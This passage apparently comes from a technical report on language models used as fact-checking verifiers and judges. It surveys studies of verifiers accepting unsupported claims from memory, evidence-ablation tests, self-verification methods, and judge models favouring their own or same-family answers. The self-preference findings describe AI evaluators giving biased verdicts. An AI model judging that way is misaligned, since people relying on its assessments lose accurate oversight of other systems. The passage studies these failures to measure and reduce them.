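Benchmarks also use verifiers to rank the models that write answers. Google's FACTS Grounding gives a model a document and a request, and judge models decide whether its long answer is fully grounded in the document. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, introduced a second version in December 2025 with judges that they describe as significantly improved. These were some of its first scores:

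| Model, December 2025 | Score on FACTS Grounding v2 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% |
| o3 | 36.2% |

Newer models didn't always do better. Gemini 3 Pro scored below Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-5.1 scored almost 20 points below GPT-5. Vectara's leaderboard, which tests summaries, shows a similar pattern. Hobbs and Hinson report that on 22 October 2026 the latest models from four leading American companies had hallucination rates between 6.5% and 19.2%, while GPT-4.1, from April 2025, had a rate of 5.6%.

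Such results could mean that newer models add more unsupported material. They could also reflect a change in style, since a model that paraphrases more will lose points if the judges give higher scores to wording close to the document. The published confidence intervals on FACTS Grounding, mostly two or three points either way, are too narrow to cover such systematic errors.

Godbole and Jia measured how far off verifiers' estimates of error rates can be for the systems they rank. On summaries of interviews, GPT-4 Turbo underestimated one system's share of unsupported claims by 12.9 percentage points. When a single unsupported claim made the whole summary count as unsupported, the worst underestimate was 29.8 points. A MiniCheck model with about the same balanced accuracy on this dataset overestimated the error rates instead.

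The rankings were somewhat more reliable than the rates. Over eight datasets, GPT-4 Turbo misjudged 26% of pairs of systems, either finding a significant difference where the human labels showed none or missing one they showed. But none of the five verifiers reversed a significant difference. A gap as wide as the one between Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 is therefore probably real, but the order of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which are 0.6 points apart, could easily change with a different judge.

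## When the verifier relies on memory instead of the context

A verifier can accept a claim because the model learned it in training, even though the context doesn't support it. The claim about Marie Curie's second Nobel Prize in the earlier example prompt could cause this mistake, because it is true but the context mentions only her 1903 prize. So could the claim that Ted Danson plays the bad guy in *The Good Place*.

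Relying on memory is a problem because a model's memory can be wrong or out of date. If the recommended dose of a medicine changed last year, a verifier that learned the old dose may pass an answer that the current leaflet contradicts. The model that wrote the answer may have learned the old dose too, and then the verifier would probably miss the mistake.

Ordinary accuracy scores can miss a verifier's reliance on memory because its memory and the context usually agree. The table gives the correct verdicts for two claims about Curie's second prize under each of three possible contexts.

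| | Claim: she won it in 1911 | Claim: she won it in 1913 |
|---|---|---|
| Context gives 1911 | supported | not supported |
| Context gives 1913 | not supported | supported |
| Context gives no year | not supported | not supported |

A verifier that used only its memory would always accept 1911 and reject 1913. It would be right both times with the first context, wrong both times with the second, and right once with the third. A test set that mostly pairs accurate documents with true and false claims resembles the first row, so this verifier could score very well on it.

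### Familiar claims pass more easily

McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, named this tendency "attestation bias". They asked three models whether each hypothesis in a set was true, false or unknown. Then they paired the hypotheses with premises whose verb phrases they had replaced with random ones. For example, "George Bush resided in Texas" does not entail "George Bush is a politician from Texas". Almost none of the premises should entail their hypotheses, although a manual check found that about a tenth did by accident.

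GPT-3.5 wrongly accepted 41.3% of the hypotheses it classed as true and 18.8% of the rest. LLaMA-65B and PaLM-540B were also about twice as likely to wrongly accept a hypothesis they classed as true as one they did not.

Names seem to trigger the model's memory. McKenna and colleagues made the same name substitutions in the premise and hypothesis, so that "India exports tons of rice" became "Helsinki exports tons of Granny Smith". The correct verdict stayed the same, but the share of entailments GPT-3.5 recognised fell from 92.3% to 55.3%. With rarely mentioned replacement names, it recognised 66.5%. Many of its original correct verdicts therefore depended on familiar facts.

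According to *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024), the bias does harm only when the model doesn't already treat the premise as true. This is common for a verifier, because company documents and recent news often contain facts that weren't in the model's training data.

### What happens when evidence is missing

Cheng and colleagues, whose comparison of prompts came up earlier, tested the problem by taking evidence away. For each hypothesis they made four sets of evidence:

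- complete: every sentence needed to support the hypothesis
- redundant: the same sentences plus some irrelevant ones
- incomplete: only some of the needed sentences
- uninformative: a random sample of the available sentences, which could include some of the needed ones but never all of them

A verifier should accept the hypothesis with the first two sets and reject it with the last two. Random guessing would be correct half the time in each condition. The language models received the plain prompt from the earlier comparison, which limits them to the evidence. The next table shows accuracy for some of the language models and for two versions of DeBERTa, a trained entailment model.

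| Verifier | EntailmentBank, complete | EntailmentBank, incomplete | EntailmentBank, uninformative | WiCE, complete | MuSiQue, complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, xxlarge | 76.8% | 83.5% | 93.2% | 45.6% | 43.6% |
| DeBERTa, xlarge | 87.1% | 79.4% | 88.2% | 54.7% | 47.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.3% | 67.9% | 88.8% | 44.2% | 31.4% |
| GPT-4o | 97.4% | 34.4% | 54.4% | 68.4% | 48.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 97.4% | 26.5% | 40.3% | 83.2% | 58.6% |
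| Claude 3 Sonnet | 99.7% | 16.8% | 43.5% | 83.2% | 47.6% |

On EntailmentBank's science facts, GPT-4o accepted about two thirds of the hypotheses with incomplete evidence. In one case, the hypothesis was that the northern hemisphere will have the most sunlight in summer, and the only evidence was that the northern hemisphere is a hemisphere of the earth. Llama 3.1 8B and Claude 3 Sonnet both accepted the hypothesis. Claude 3 Sonnet also accepted it when the evidence was three statements about synonyms, such as "Sunshine means sunlight."

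Cheng and colleagues conclude that the models filled the gaps from memory. This is probably right, although they did not test which hypotheses the models would accept without evidence. Some of the missing statements are also so obvious that a reader wouldn't need them. This objection is weaker for the uninformative sets, which usually lacked more than an obvious step, yet GPT-4o still accepted 45.6% of those hypotheses. GPT-4o also rejected about 85% of hypotheses with incomplete evidence on WiCE and MuSiQue, where the facts are more obscure. One WiCE hypothesis, for example, gives the vote count in an Iraqi presidential election.

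The stricter verifiers also rejected many supported hypotheses, even with complete evidence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected more than half of them on WiCE and more than two thirds on MuSiQue, and the larger DeBERTa rejected over half on both. For a fairer comparison, we can average the results for complete and incomplete evidence. The larger DeBERTa then beats GPT-4o by 80% to 66% on EntailmentBank, but GPT-4o leads by 77% to 72% on WiCE. The trained model was less likely to accept a claim just because it was common knowledge, but it was not better at checking claims in general.

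Irrelevant sentences changed the language models' accuracy by only a few points in most cases. But on the long passages in MuSiQue, they lowered the larger DeBERTa's acceptance rate for supported hypotheses from 43.6% to 26.6%. All these models are old by late 2026, so the percentages are a poor guide to current verifiers, but the test is easy to repeat.

### Removing the sentences that a verifier cites

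In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) remove the evidence that the verifier itself cites. The verifier reads a claim and a numbered list of sentences, labels the claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information, and cites the sentences behind its verdict. A program then deletes the cited sentences and runs the verifier again, repeating this for four rounds.

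The full text supports or refutes every claim in the test. Once the evidence has gone, the verifier should switch to "not enough information". Its accuracy against the original labels should then fall to zero, so in this test a fall in accuracy is a good result. If *a*₀ is the accuracy with the full text and *a*₁ to *a*₄ are the accuracies after each deletion, the three measures are

immediate sensitivity = 1 − *a*₁/*a*₀

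end-state retention = 1 − *a*₄/*a*₀

ideal offset = 1 − (*a*₁ + *a*₂ + *a*₃ + *a*₄)/4

Higher is better for all three measures. The name "end-state retention" is misleading, because a high value means that the verifier retained few of its original verdicts. If accuracy starts at 80% and then falls to 40%, 24%, 16% and 16%, immediate sensitivity is 0.5, end-state retention is 0.8 and ideal offset is 0.76. Ideal offset ignores the starting accuracy, so a verifier that got every verdict wrong from the start would have a perfect score.

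The table gives the three measures as percentages, in that order. The last two rows show versions of Llama 3.1 8B that Deng and colleagues fine-tuned on FEVER, a dataset of claims about Wikipedia articles. REAL is their own training method.

| Verifier | FEVER | SciFact | Climate-FEVER | Check-COVID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 55 / 78 / 71 | 63 / 99 / 87 | 75 / 97 / 93 | 66 / 97 / 86 |
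| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 75 / 98 / 91 | 76 / 98 / 92 | 74 / 97 / 94 | 71 / 96 / 89 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 67 / 95 / 85 | 74 / 100 / 92 | 80 / 100 / 96 | 69 / 100 / 89 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44 / 68 / 63 | 48 / 93 / 76 | 37 / 73 / 71 | 45 / 93 / 74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 11 / 11 / 14 | 10 / 15 / 23 | 4 / 8 / 20 | 9 / 18 / 24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, REAL | 99 / 100 / 100 | 92 / 100 / 98 | 96 / 100 / 99 | 93 / 100 / 98 |

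After the first deletion on FEVER, GPT-4o-mini kept 45% of its original accuracy and the unmodified Llama kept 56%. Random switching between "supported" and "refuted" doesn't explain the later drops in accuracy, because it never exceeded 3% for any model.

### Did the verdicts really come from memory?

A verifier can correctly keep its verdict after a supporting sentence is deleted, without relying on memory, if another supporting sentence remains in the context. FEVER's annotators marked enough evidence to settle each claim, not every relevant sentence, and an encyclopedia article often repeats its main facts.

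The later rounds help to separate repeated evidence from memory, because deleting more sentences removes the remaining evidence but doesn't change what the model learned in training. On SciFact, GPT-4o-mini kept 37% of its accuracy after the first deletion and only 1% after the fourth, which suggests repeated evidence in the text more than reliance on memory. On FEVER it still kept 22% after the last round, and the unmodified Llama kept 32%, which is better evidence of memory. Deng and colleagues conclude that off-the-shelf models rely more on memory than on evidence. This goes further than their results, because in 10 of the 16 combinations of off-the-shelf model and dataset, the verifier had lost at least 96% of its original accuracy by the last round.

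The second reason is that the verifier may cite the wrong sentences, so the program deletes those and leaves the real evidence in place. On FEVER, the unmodified Llama gave the correct label for 83.1% of claims, and for 76.3% it also cited at least one sentence that the annotators had marked. Only about 8% of its correct verdicts came without any marked evidence, which is too few to explain why so many verdicts stayed the same after the deletion. But it missed about 30% of the marked sentences, and those remained in the text. The problem is worse for the ordinary fine-tuned model on Climate-FEVER, which cited only a third of the marked evidence. Its immediate sensitivity of 4% is therefore weak evidence of whether it relied on memory.

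This model had another reason not to answer "not enough information". Deng and colleagues had excluded claims with that label from their data, so training rewarded only "supported" and "refuted". Its accuracy on FEVER was still about 86% after the deletions. Guessing between two labels would give roughly 50%, so the model was getting information from its memory, from leftover evidence or perhaps from clues in the wording of the claims.

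They also examined Llama's internal activations. As the evidence disappeared, the activations generally moved towards those seen when Llama judged the claim with no text at all. They interpret this as a return to memory. However, a prompt with less evidence is more like a prompt with none, so even a verifier that correctly changed its verdict should show some movement in that direction.

A simpler check would be to give the verifier each claim without any context. If it accepts a claim both with no context and with a context that lacks the evidence, it is most likely relying on memory.

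### Training a verifier to notice missing evidence

REAL, short for Rigorous Evidence Ablation Learning, uses every training claim twice. The model sees the claim *c* with the full set of sentences *S* and learns to give the correct label *l* and cite the evidence *E*. It also sees the claim with the evidence deleted and learns to answer "not enough information" and cite nothing. The training minimises

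loss = −log *P*(*l*, *E* | *c*, *S*) − log *P*(not enough information, no evidence | *c*, *S* without *E*)

Each term is large when the model gives the correct output a low probability. A model that always answers from memory does badly on the second term, because the claim is the same in both cases and only the evidence differs.

If any supporting evidence stayed in the text, this training would teach the model to reject claims that the text still supports. Deng and colleagues therefore had three other language models look for supporting sentences, and also removed any that at least two of them found.

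With the full text, REAL's accuracy was within a point of ordinary fine-tuning on FEVER, SciFact and Check-COVID. On Climate-FEVER, REAL scored 74.9% and ordinary fine-tuning scored 84.5%. REAL may have made the model too likely to reject supported claims, or memory may have inflated the ordinary model's score, since climate claims are widely discussed. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

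The method transferred well from FEVER to the other datasets and also worked on Qwen2.5-7B. But the test removes evidence in much the same way as training, so the near-perfect scores are less impressive than they look. A stronger test would pair true, well-known claims with documents that never contained the evidence.

### Contexts that contradict what the model knows

A verifier that relies on memory can also reject a claim that the context supports. Researchers can test for this by changing a fact in the context, as in the second row of the Curie table.

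In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave 13 language models a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and asked whether the candidate was correct according to the reference. Then they altered the reference. In one example, the question is who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*, and the altered reference is "Bing Russell" instead of "Shere Khan". The candidate matches the altered reference, but the judging model marked it as incorrect because the right answer "should be Shere Khan".

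On SciQ, a set of science questions, these random replacements cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 98.5% to 49.8%. It accepted only 14% of the answers that matched the altered reference. When the replacement was wrong but plausible, its accuracy fell less, from 99.1% to 77.1%. GPT-5 lost only 2.3 points with random replacements. Reasoning seems to help. Qwen3-30B's accuracy fell from 98.6% to 49.3%, while the version that reasons before answering fell from 99.0% to 85.2%.

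Lee and colleagues also ran a control in which the altered reference matched the judge's memory, and accuracy hardly changed. The judges could therefore follow the instructions, and their errors came from the conflict between the reference and their memory.

These results come from grading answers and may not fully apply to checking claims against a context. A reference of one or two words is weak evidence against what the judge learned in training, and "Bing Russell" looks like a data error. A whole document that consistently gives the altered fact would be a more realistic test.

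The benchmark TKFQA shows how to build such documents. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Benchmarking and Training for Factuality Consistency and Order-Robust Grounded Reasoning*, start with a Wikipedia table and replace one entry with another of the same type, for example making London the capital of France. They then edit the linked article to place London in the USA, and change a fact about the USA in a set of linked facts from Wikidata. A model can answer the questions correctly only by following the altered facts. The benchmark tests question answering, but someone could turn its questions and answers into claims for a verifier.

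The model has no memory of invented facts, such as those about the Marlow clinic, so its errors on them must have a cause other than memory. But a verifier that does well on invented facts could still fail when it recognises a claim. A good test set therefore also needs altered facts and claims that are true but not supported by the context.

### When memory is all the model has

A verifier's accuracy can hide its reliance on memory even when it is given no context. Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, asked Qwen3-14B to judge 2,554 real claims as true or false without any evidence, then repeated the test with placeholders instead of names, dates and places. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 71.0% to 67.8%, but the share of true claims that the model recognised fell from 42.1% to 13.1%. The model also rejected more of the false claims, which made up 68% of the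 data, and this offset most of the loss.

Hiding the names also makes a claim harder to judge for reasons unrelated to memory. Lu and Setiawan controlled for this with GPT-2 XL, whose training data predates nearly all the events. It accepted more of the true claims with the names hidden. This supports their view that Qwen had remembered the outcomes, although GPT-2 XL is also a much weaker model.

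The model has only its memory to go on in this test, so using it is not a mistake. In *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval*, Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026) treat fact checking from memory as a task in its own right and estimate from a model's internal signals whether a claim is true. They distinguish this from checking whether a claim is faithful to a retrieved text. A system could run both checks, but it should report the results separately, because a combined score would hide claims that are true but unsupported by the text.

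### Remedies and how well they work

The simplest remedy is to tell the verifier to use only the context, but its effect varies. When McKenna and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to ignore whether the statements were true, it wrongly accepted 39.0% of the hypotheses it already treated as true, compared with 41.3% without the instruction. Lee and colleagues had more success with GPT-4o. The next table shows how many percentage points of accuracy GPT-4o lost when the references were altered, averaged over four datasets.

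| Prompt | Random replacement | Plausible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 36.5 | 13.6 |
| Told to use only the reference | 24.2 | 12.3 |
| Solved examples with altered references | 34.2 | 16.0 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 39.3 | 7.6 |
| Majority vote over several lines of reasoning | 41.1 | 5.7 |

When the replacements were random, the instruction removed about a third of the loss. Reasoning helped when the altered reference was plausible, but did slightly more harm than good when the alteration was absurd. Lee and colleagues read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, and in all of them the model had relied on its own knowledge instead of the reference.

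Describing the error to the verifier may work better than just forbidding outside sources. For example, the judge prompt in *Co-Evolving Structured Knowledge and Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) tells the judge to allow paraphrases and direct inferences, but to count a fact as unsupported if it is known to be true only from outside knowledge. This wording still needs testing.

Another option is to put solved examples in the prompt. They hardly helped in the table, but those examples dealt with altered references. An example like the one about Curie's second prize is closer to a verifier's problem. In the experiment by Seo and colleagues described earlier, combining examples with stricter instructions made several models accept far fewer claims that depended on outside knowledge. REAL is the strongest evidence that such cases can teach a model to look for the evidence, but it changes the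 model's weights, which a prompt can't do.

Developers can also require a verifier to quote the words that support a claim. A program can then check that the quotation appears in the context, which rules out invented evidence but doesn't show whether the quotation supports the claim. In one example from Deng and colleagues, the claim was that Queen is a British rock band formed in London. When the supporting sentence was removed from the context, a Llama model kept its verdict and cited a different sentence. A second check with only the claim and the quotation could catch this, but it would also reject claims whose evidence is spread over several passages.

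Replacing names with placeholders in both the context and the claim makes it harder for a model to recognise a fact it has memorised. With GPT-3.5, this narrowed the performance gap between claims where memory pointed to the right verdict and claims where it pointed to the wrong one. But the model also identified only 75.7% of entailments, down from 92.3%.

Finally, a trained entailment model can provide a second verdict. When Cheng and colleagues added this verdict to the language models' prompts, the models caught more cases of missing evidence but also rejected more supported hypotheses. Requiring both verifiers to accept a claim would be stricter still. On MuSiQue, the larger DeBERTa accepted only 43.6% of hypotheses with complete evidence, so the two verifiers together could accept at most that share.

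A verifier that is too strict also makes errors when the context is incomplete. In a small pilot, *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) compared two judges with a person's labels for 20 answers. A custom judge agreed with the person on 19 of them, while RAGAS, a standard tool for measuring faithfulness to a context, agreed on 15. RAGAS counts everything that the context doesn't state as unsupported, including "I don't have that information". A system that used it to filter answers could therefore block those that correctly say the context lacks the information.

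## Language models checking their own answers

The easiest way to check an answer is to send it back to the model that wrote it. The check then relies on the same learned information as the answer, including anything wrong or outdated.

A model that checks its own answers may miss errors because it is a weak verifier, because it is biased towards its own answers, or both. Suppose it accepts 40% of the unsupported claims in its own answers. If it also accepts 40% of equally subtle unsupported claims in other models' answers, it is a weak verifier but shows no bias towards its own answers. If it accepts only 20% of the other models' claims, it is biased, and an outside verifier of the same ability would catch more of its errors.

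### Asking a model whether its answer is true

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had a model answer a question, then showed it the question and its answer and asked whether the answer was true or false. They wrote P(True) for the probability that the model gave to "True". If a model answered that Marie Curie won her second Nobel Prize in 1913, and P(True) was only 0.3, a system could withhold the answer.

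"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" tested models of up to 52 billion parameters on trivia, story completion, arithmetic, word problems and programming. P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own answer being true, helped to separate right answers from wrong ones, and larger models did better. Solved examples in the prompt mainly improved calibration. Showing the model several other answers it had sampled for the same question also helped. For example, a model checking "1911" might also see "1913".

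The models tended to rate their own answers as more plausible, which made the task harder. This was probably because whatever led a model to write "1913" also raised the probability of "True" afterwards. The models could not identify which text in the prompt they had written, so the bias was not deliberate.

P(True) concerns whether an answer is true, not whether the context supports it. To check support, the prompt would have to include the context and ask whether it supports the answer, which amounts to the label-probability method described earlier.

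### Working backwards from the answer

Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Better Reasoners with Self-Verification*, used an answer to reconstruct the facts in the question. In their example, Jackie has 10 apples, Adam has 8, and the question is how many more Jackie has. The method has four steps:

1. The model answers several times with some randomness and gives two candidates, 18 and 2.
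2. It rewrites the question and each candidate as a statement, such as "Jackie has 18 apples more than Adam".
3. The program adds the statement to the problem, replaces one of the original numbers with X and asks the model for X. With the candidate 2 and Adam's 8 apples, X should be 10, which matches the original. With the candidate 18, it should be 26.
4. The program repeats this and picks the candidate that most often gives back the original numbers.

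If the problem contains the facts *f*₁ to *f*_R and the program makes *P* runs, the score of a candidate *y* is

score(*y*) = number of cases, over all *P* runs and *R* facts, in which the model recovers *f*ᵣ from *y* and the other facts

For questions without numbers, the model instead judges whether the facts and the statement are consistent, and the score is the number of "True" replies.

Backward verification raised an early GPT-3.5 model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 60.8% to 65.1%. On commonsense questions, the gain was only 0.4 points. Taking the most common answer from many samples reached 78.0% on GSM8K, and adding backward verification raised that by only 0.3 points.

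The method also works better for arithmetic than for documents. The numbers in a word problem can be calculated from one another, but a reader who knows only that the Marlow clinic opened in 2009 can't work out when it stopped admitting overnight patients.

### Chain-of-verification and self-correction

*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) describes a procedure for longer answers. The model writes a draft, lists questions that would test its facts, answers them and revises the draft where the answers contradict it. For example, if the draft gives 1913 as the year of Marie Curie's second Nobel Prize, the model might list the question "When did Marie Curie win her second Nobel Prize?", answer "1911" and correct the draft. Putting each question in a new prompt without the draft prevents the model from copying the error.

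The same model does all four steps, and without outside information it can answer only from memory. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that it may therefore confirm a wrong answer. A verifier can avoid this by answering the questions from the context. The procedure then tests whether the context supports the original answer, provided that the model reports when the context lacks the information and doesn't fill the gap from memory.

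Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes did worse after trying. Reviewing answers can easily lower a model's score when most of them are already right. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, then reviews its answers, correcting 5 wrong ones but changing 8 right ones to wrong. Its score falls to 77, even though it fixed a quarter of its errors and changed only a tenth of its correct answers.

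### Does this still hold for reasoning models?

The models in these early experiments are far behind those of late 2026. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 open-weight models, including reasoning models, on nine sets of problems. The models checked their own solutions, those of related models and those of models from other families.

Their main measure is verifier gain. If a system keeps generating answers until the verifier accepts one, the accuracy of the accepted answers approaches the verifier's precision, so

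verifier gain = precision − accuracy of the answering model

Suppose 60 of 100 answers are right, and the verifier accepts 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. It accepts 54 right answers and 12 wrong ones, so its precision is 82%, a gain of 22 points over accepting every answer. If it accepted 60% of the wrong ones, the gain would be only 9 points.

For the reasoning models, which came from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families, gains were minimal when they checked their own answers, somewhat larger when they checked answers from other models in the same family, and largest when they checked answers from a different family. Lu and colleagues also compared models from two Qwen families before and after reasoning training, and found that the training made them more likely to accept their own wrong answers.

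Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models gain little from a separate check because they already check their work while solving the problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. These phrases don't prove that the checking was effective, but the explanation is plausible. The 2023 result therefore seems to hold in a changed form for reasoning models, which can correct themselves as they work but gain little from being asked to check the finished answer.

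Training can improve self-checking. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), small models learned to check their own solutions much more accurately and also became better at checking other models' solutions.

The advantage of checking across families may partly reflect differences in how hard the errors are to spot. A strong model's remaining errors are probably hard for any checker to find, and the other models whose answers it checks are weaker on average, so it would look worse at checking its own answers even if it were impartial.

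### Problem difficulty and the strength of the two models

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, examined these factors separately. They had each of 15 models (GPT-4o and 14 open-weight models) give 64 answers to each of 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning about text. They measured a problem's difficulty by the average success rate of all 15 models. Each model then judged eight of every model's answers to each problem, four right and four wrong where possible, without seeing the correct solution.

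Verifiers accepted correct answers more reliably on easy problems, but their ability to catch wrong answers showed no clear trend with difficulty. They tended to solve the problem themselves and compare results, so a mistake in their own solution could make them reject a correct answer. On hard problems, 39.1% of false rejections involved such a mistake.

The strength of the answering model mainly affected how often verifiers accepted wrong answers. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong answers by Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradict themselves or make other obvious slips, whereas a strong model may make one early mistake and then reason consistently from it.

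Verifiers that were better at solving problems themselves were generally more accurate. Accuracy rose steadily with this ability on problems of medium difficulty, but levelled off at about 65% on hard mathematics problems. When the answers came from a strong model, a small verifier, Qwen2.5-7B, was nearly as useful as GPT-4o because neither caught many of the errors.

A good verifier could also make up for a weaker answering model. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma 2 9B scored 10.3 points below the 27B version. When GPT-4o filtered the answers of both, the gap shrank to 2.5 points.

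*Hard2Verify* (2025) reports a similar pattern for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on difficult open-ended mathematics. All three found errors more easily in the answers of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of them. Gemini and GPT-5 were both worst at finding errors in Gemini's answers, so Gemini may have missed its own errors because they were harder to spot, rather than through favouritism. However, Gemini recognised more correct answers when they were its own (92.9%) than when they were GPT-5's (85.1%).

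### Why a given context may make checking easier

A verifier with a context can check an answer against the text instead of solving the problem from scratch. To check whether day patients can visit the Marlow clinic on Wednesdays, it only has to find the sentence about weekdays and compare it with the claim. This should prevent many of the false rejections that Zhou and colleagues traced to the verifier's own wrong solutions.

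A context also lets the verifier look up facts it may not know, if the document states them. Lu and colleagues found larger gains on mathematics and logic puzzles than on questions that depend on knowledge. A completed Sudoku is easier to check than to solve, but checking a fact from memory takes the same knowledge as recalling it.

Neither study tested this by giving a verifier the same claims with and without a context. The closest evidence comes from Zhou and colleagues' reasoning problems, some of which ask what follows from a short passage. Verifiers scored below chance on the hardest of these reasoning problems, so having the relevant text doesn't guarantee a good verdict. But the reasoning problems also included graduate-level science questions, which require outside knowledge, and the verifiers judged worked solutions, not single claims.

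The advantage is probably greatest for claims that one sentence of the context can confirm or refute. To check a claim that combines several dates, the verifier still has to work out the result, and a strong model's error in such a claim may be as hard to spot as one in a mathematical solution.

### When a preference for one's own answers is a bias

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, studied models that judged summaries of news articles. The better a model was at recognising its own text, the more it favoured that text. This raised the worry that models rate text more highly because they wrote it.

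A good model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with known correct answers to separate justified preference from bias. Stronger models favoured their own answers more, but much of this preference was justified. Judges still chose their own wrong answers, mainly on questions that they answered badly.

On those questions, the judge may be unable to recognise mistakes in any model's answers, including its own. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore compared a judge's votes on its own answers with its votes on another model's answers. Only 51% of the examples in earlier findings remained statistically significant, although these accounted for 89.6% of the total self-preference. Poor judgement evidently explains some, but not all, of the reported bias.

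### Three ways to allow for quality

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, compared answers of similar quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored answers by 20 other models to 100 prompts, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points on a ten-point scale. Each of the 20 models then chose between its own answer and an equal one, once in each order. The measure is

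self-preference = share of pairs in which the judge picks its own answer in both orders − the same share for a designated answer when both answers come from other models

| Judge | Picks its own answer | Baseline | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +22.6 points |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 points |
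| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 points |

Eight models significantly favoured their own answers and nine significantly favoured other models' answers. Self-preference is therefore not universal, at least by this measure.

The measure has two weaknesses. GPT-5 and Gemini agreed to within 0.25 points on fewer than half of the answers, so some "equal" pairs probably differed in quality. The baseline also can't fully remove a judge's general preferences for length or style, although Yang and colleagues say it does. Each pair of other models' answers enters the baseline twice, once with each answer as the designated one, so the baseline is just half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent. If a judge favors long answers and also writes them, the measure would still count that preference as self-preference.

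Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, studied preference within model families, using judges that never saw their own answers. They compared how much support an answer received from a judge in its own family with how much it received from the other judges. If *P*(*j*, *c*) is the average support that judge family *j* gives to answers from family *c*, the extra support for family *f* is

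lift = *P*(*f*, *f*) − average of *P*(*j*, *f*) over the other judge families *j*

| Family of the answer | Judge from the same family | Other judges | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 points |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 points |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 points |

Awuni and colleagues calculated the lifts before rounding. Holding the answers fixed and changing the judge gives Qwen and Yi the same lift. The more obvious method, comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, gives Qwen a bias of 16 points and Yi a bias slightly below zero, because Qwen's answers were the best and Yi's the worst.

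Familiar wording may explain much of why judge models favor answers from their own model family. The judges gave higher probabilities to text from their own family, and controlling for this reduced the statistical link between family and judgments of support by 61%. All the models were old and open-weight, so the size of the effect may be different in current models.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) used much newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Eight models answered 620 questions from doctors, and each model ranked all eight answers without seeing which model wrote each one. On average, models ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the average rank given by the other seven. The difference ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen3.8-27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

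If other judges already rank a model's answers near the top, the model can't rank them much higher. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of the competing answers, which implies an average rank of about 1.04, while the other judges gave its answers an average rank of about 2.0. The difference of 0.97 places was almost the largest it could have had, although three other models had larger differences.

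Comparing ranks for the same answer controls for differences in quality between answers, but not for differences in medical opinion between models. A model that tends to favor a certain treatment could recommend it and then rank that recommendation highly, even if the model has no bias toward its own writing. Physicians had not finished reviewing the answers, so it is unclear which rankings were closest to expert opinion.

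### Hiding and revealing the author

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed writing style from the comparison by having ten models each choose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200. The models then scored the selections on a seven-point scale, and seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average scores. The difference disappeared when the researchers accounted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores.

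Then they labeled each selection as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", and half of the labels were false. The next table compares the results with those of a test in which Ansari and colleagues showed the models' real names on 200 of the medical questions.

| Study | Author hidden | Author shown |
|---|---|---|
| Chae and colleagues, story elements | no self-preference after controls | 0.43 points higher if labelled as the judge's own than if labelled as another model's |
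| Ansari and colleagues, medical answers | own answer 1.24 places higher | own answer 1.15 places higher |

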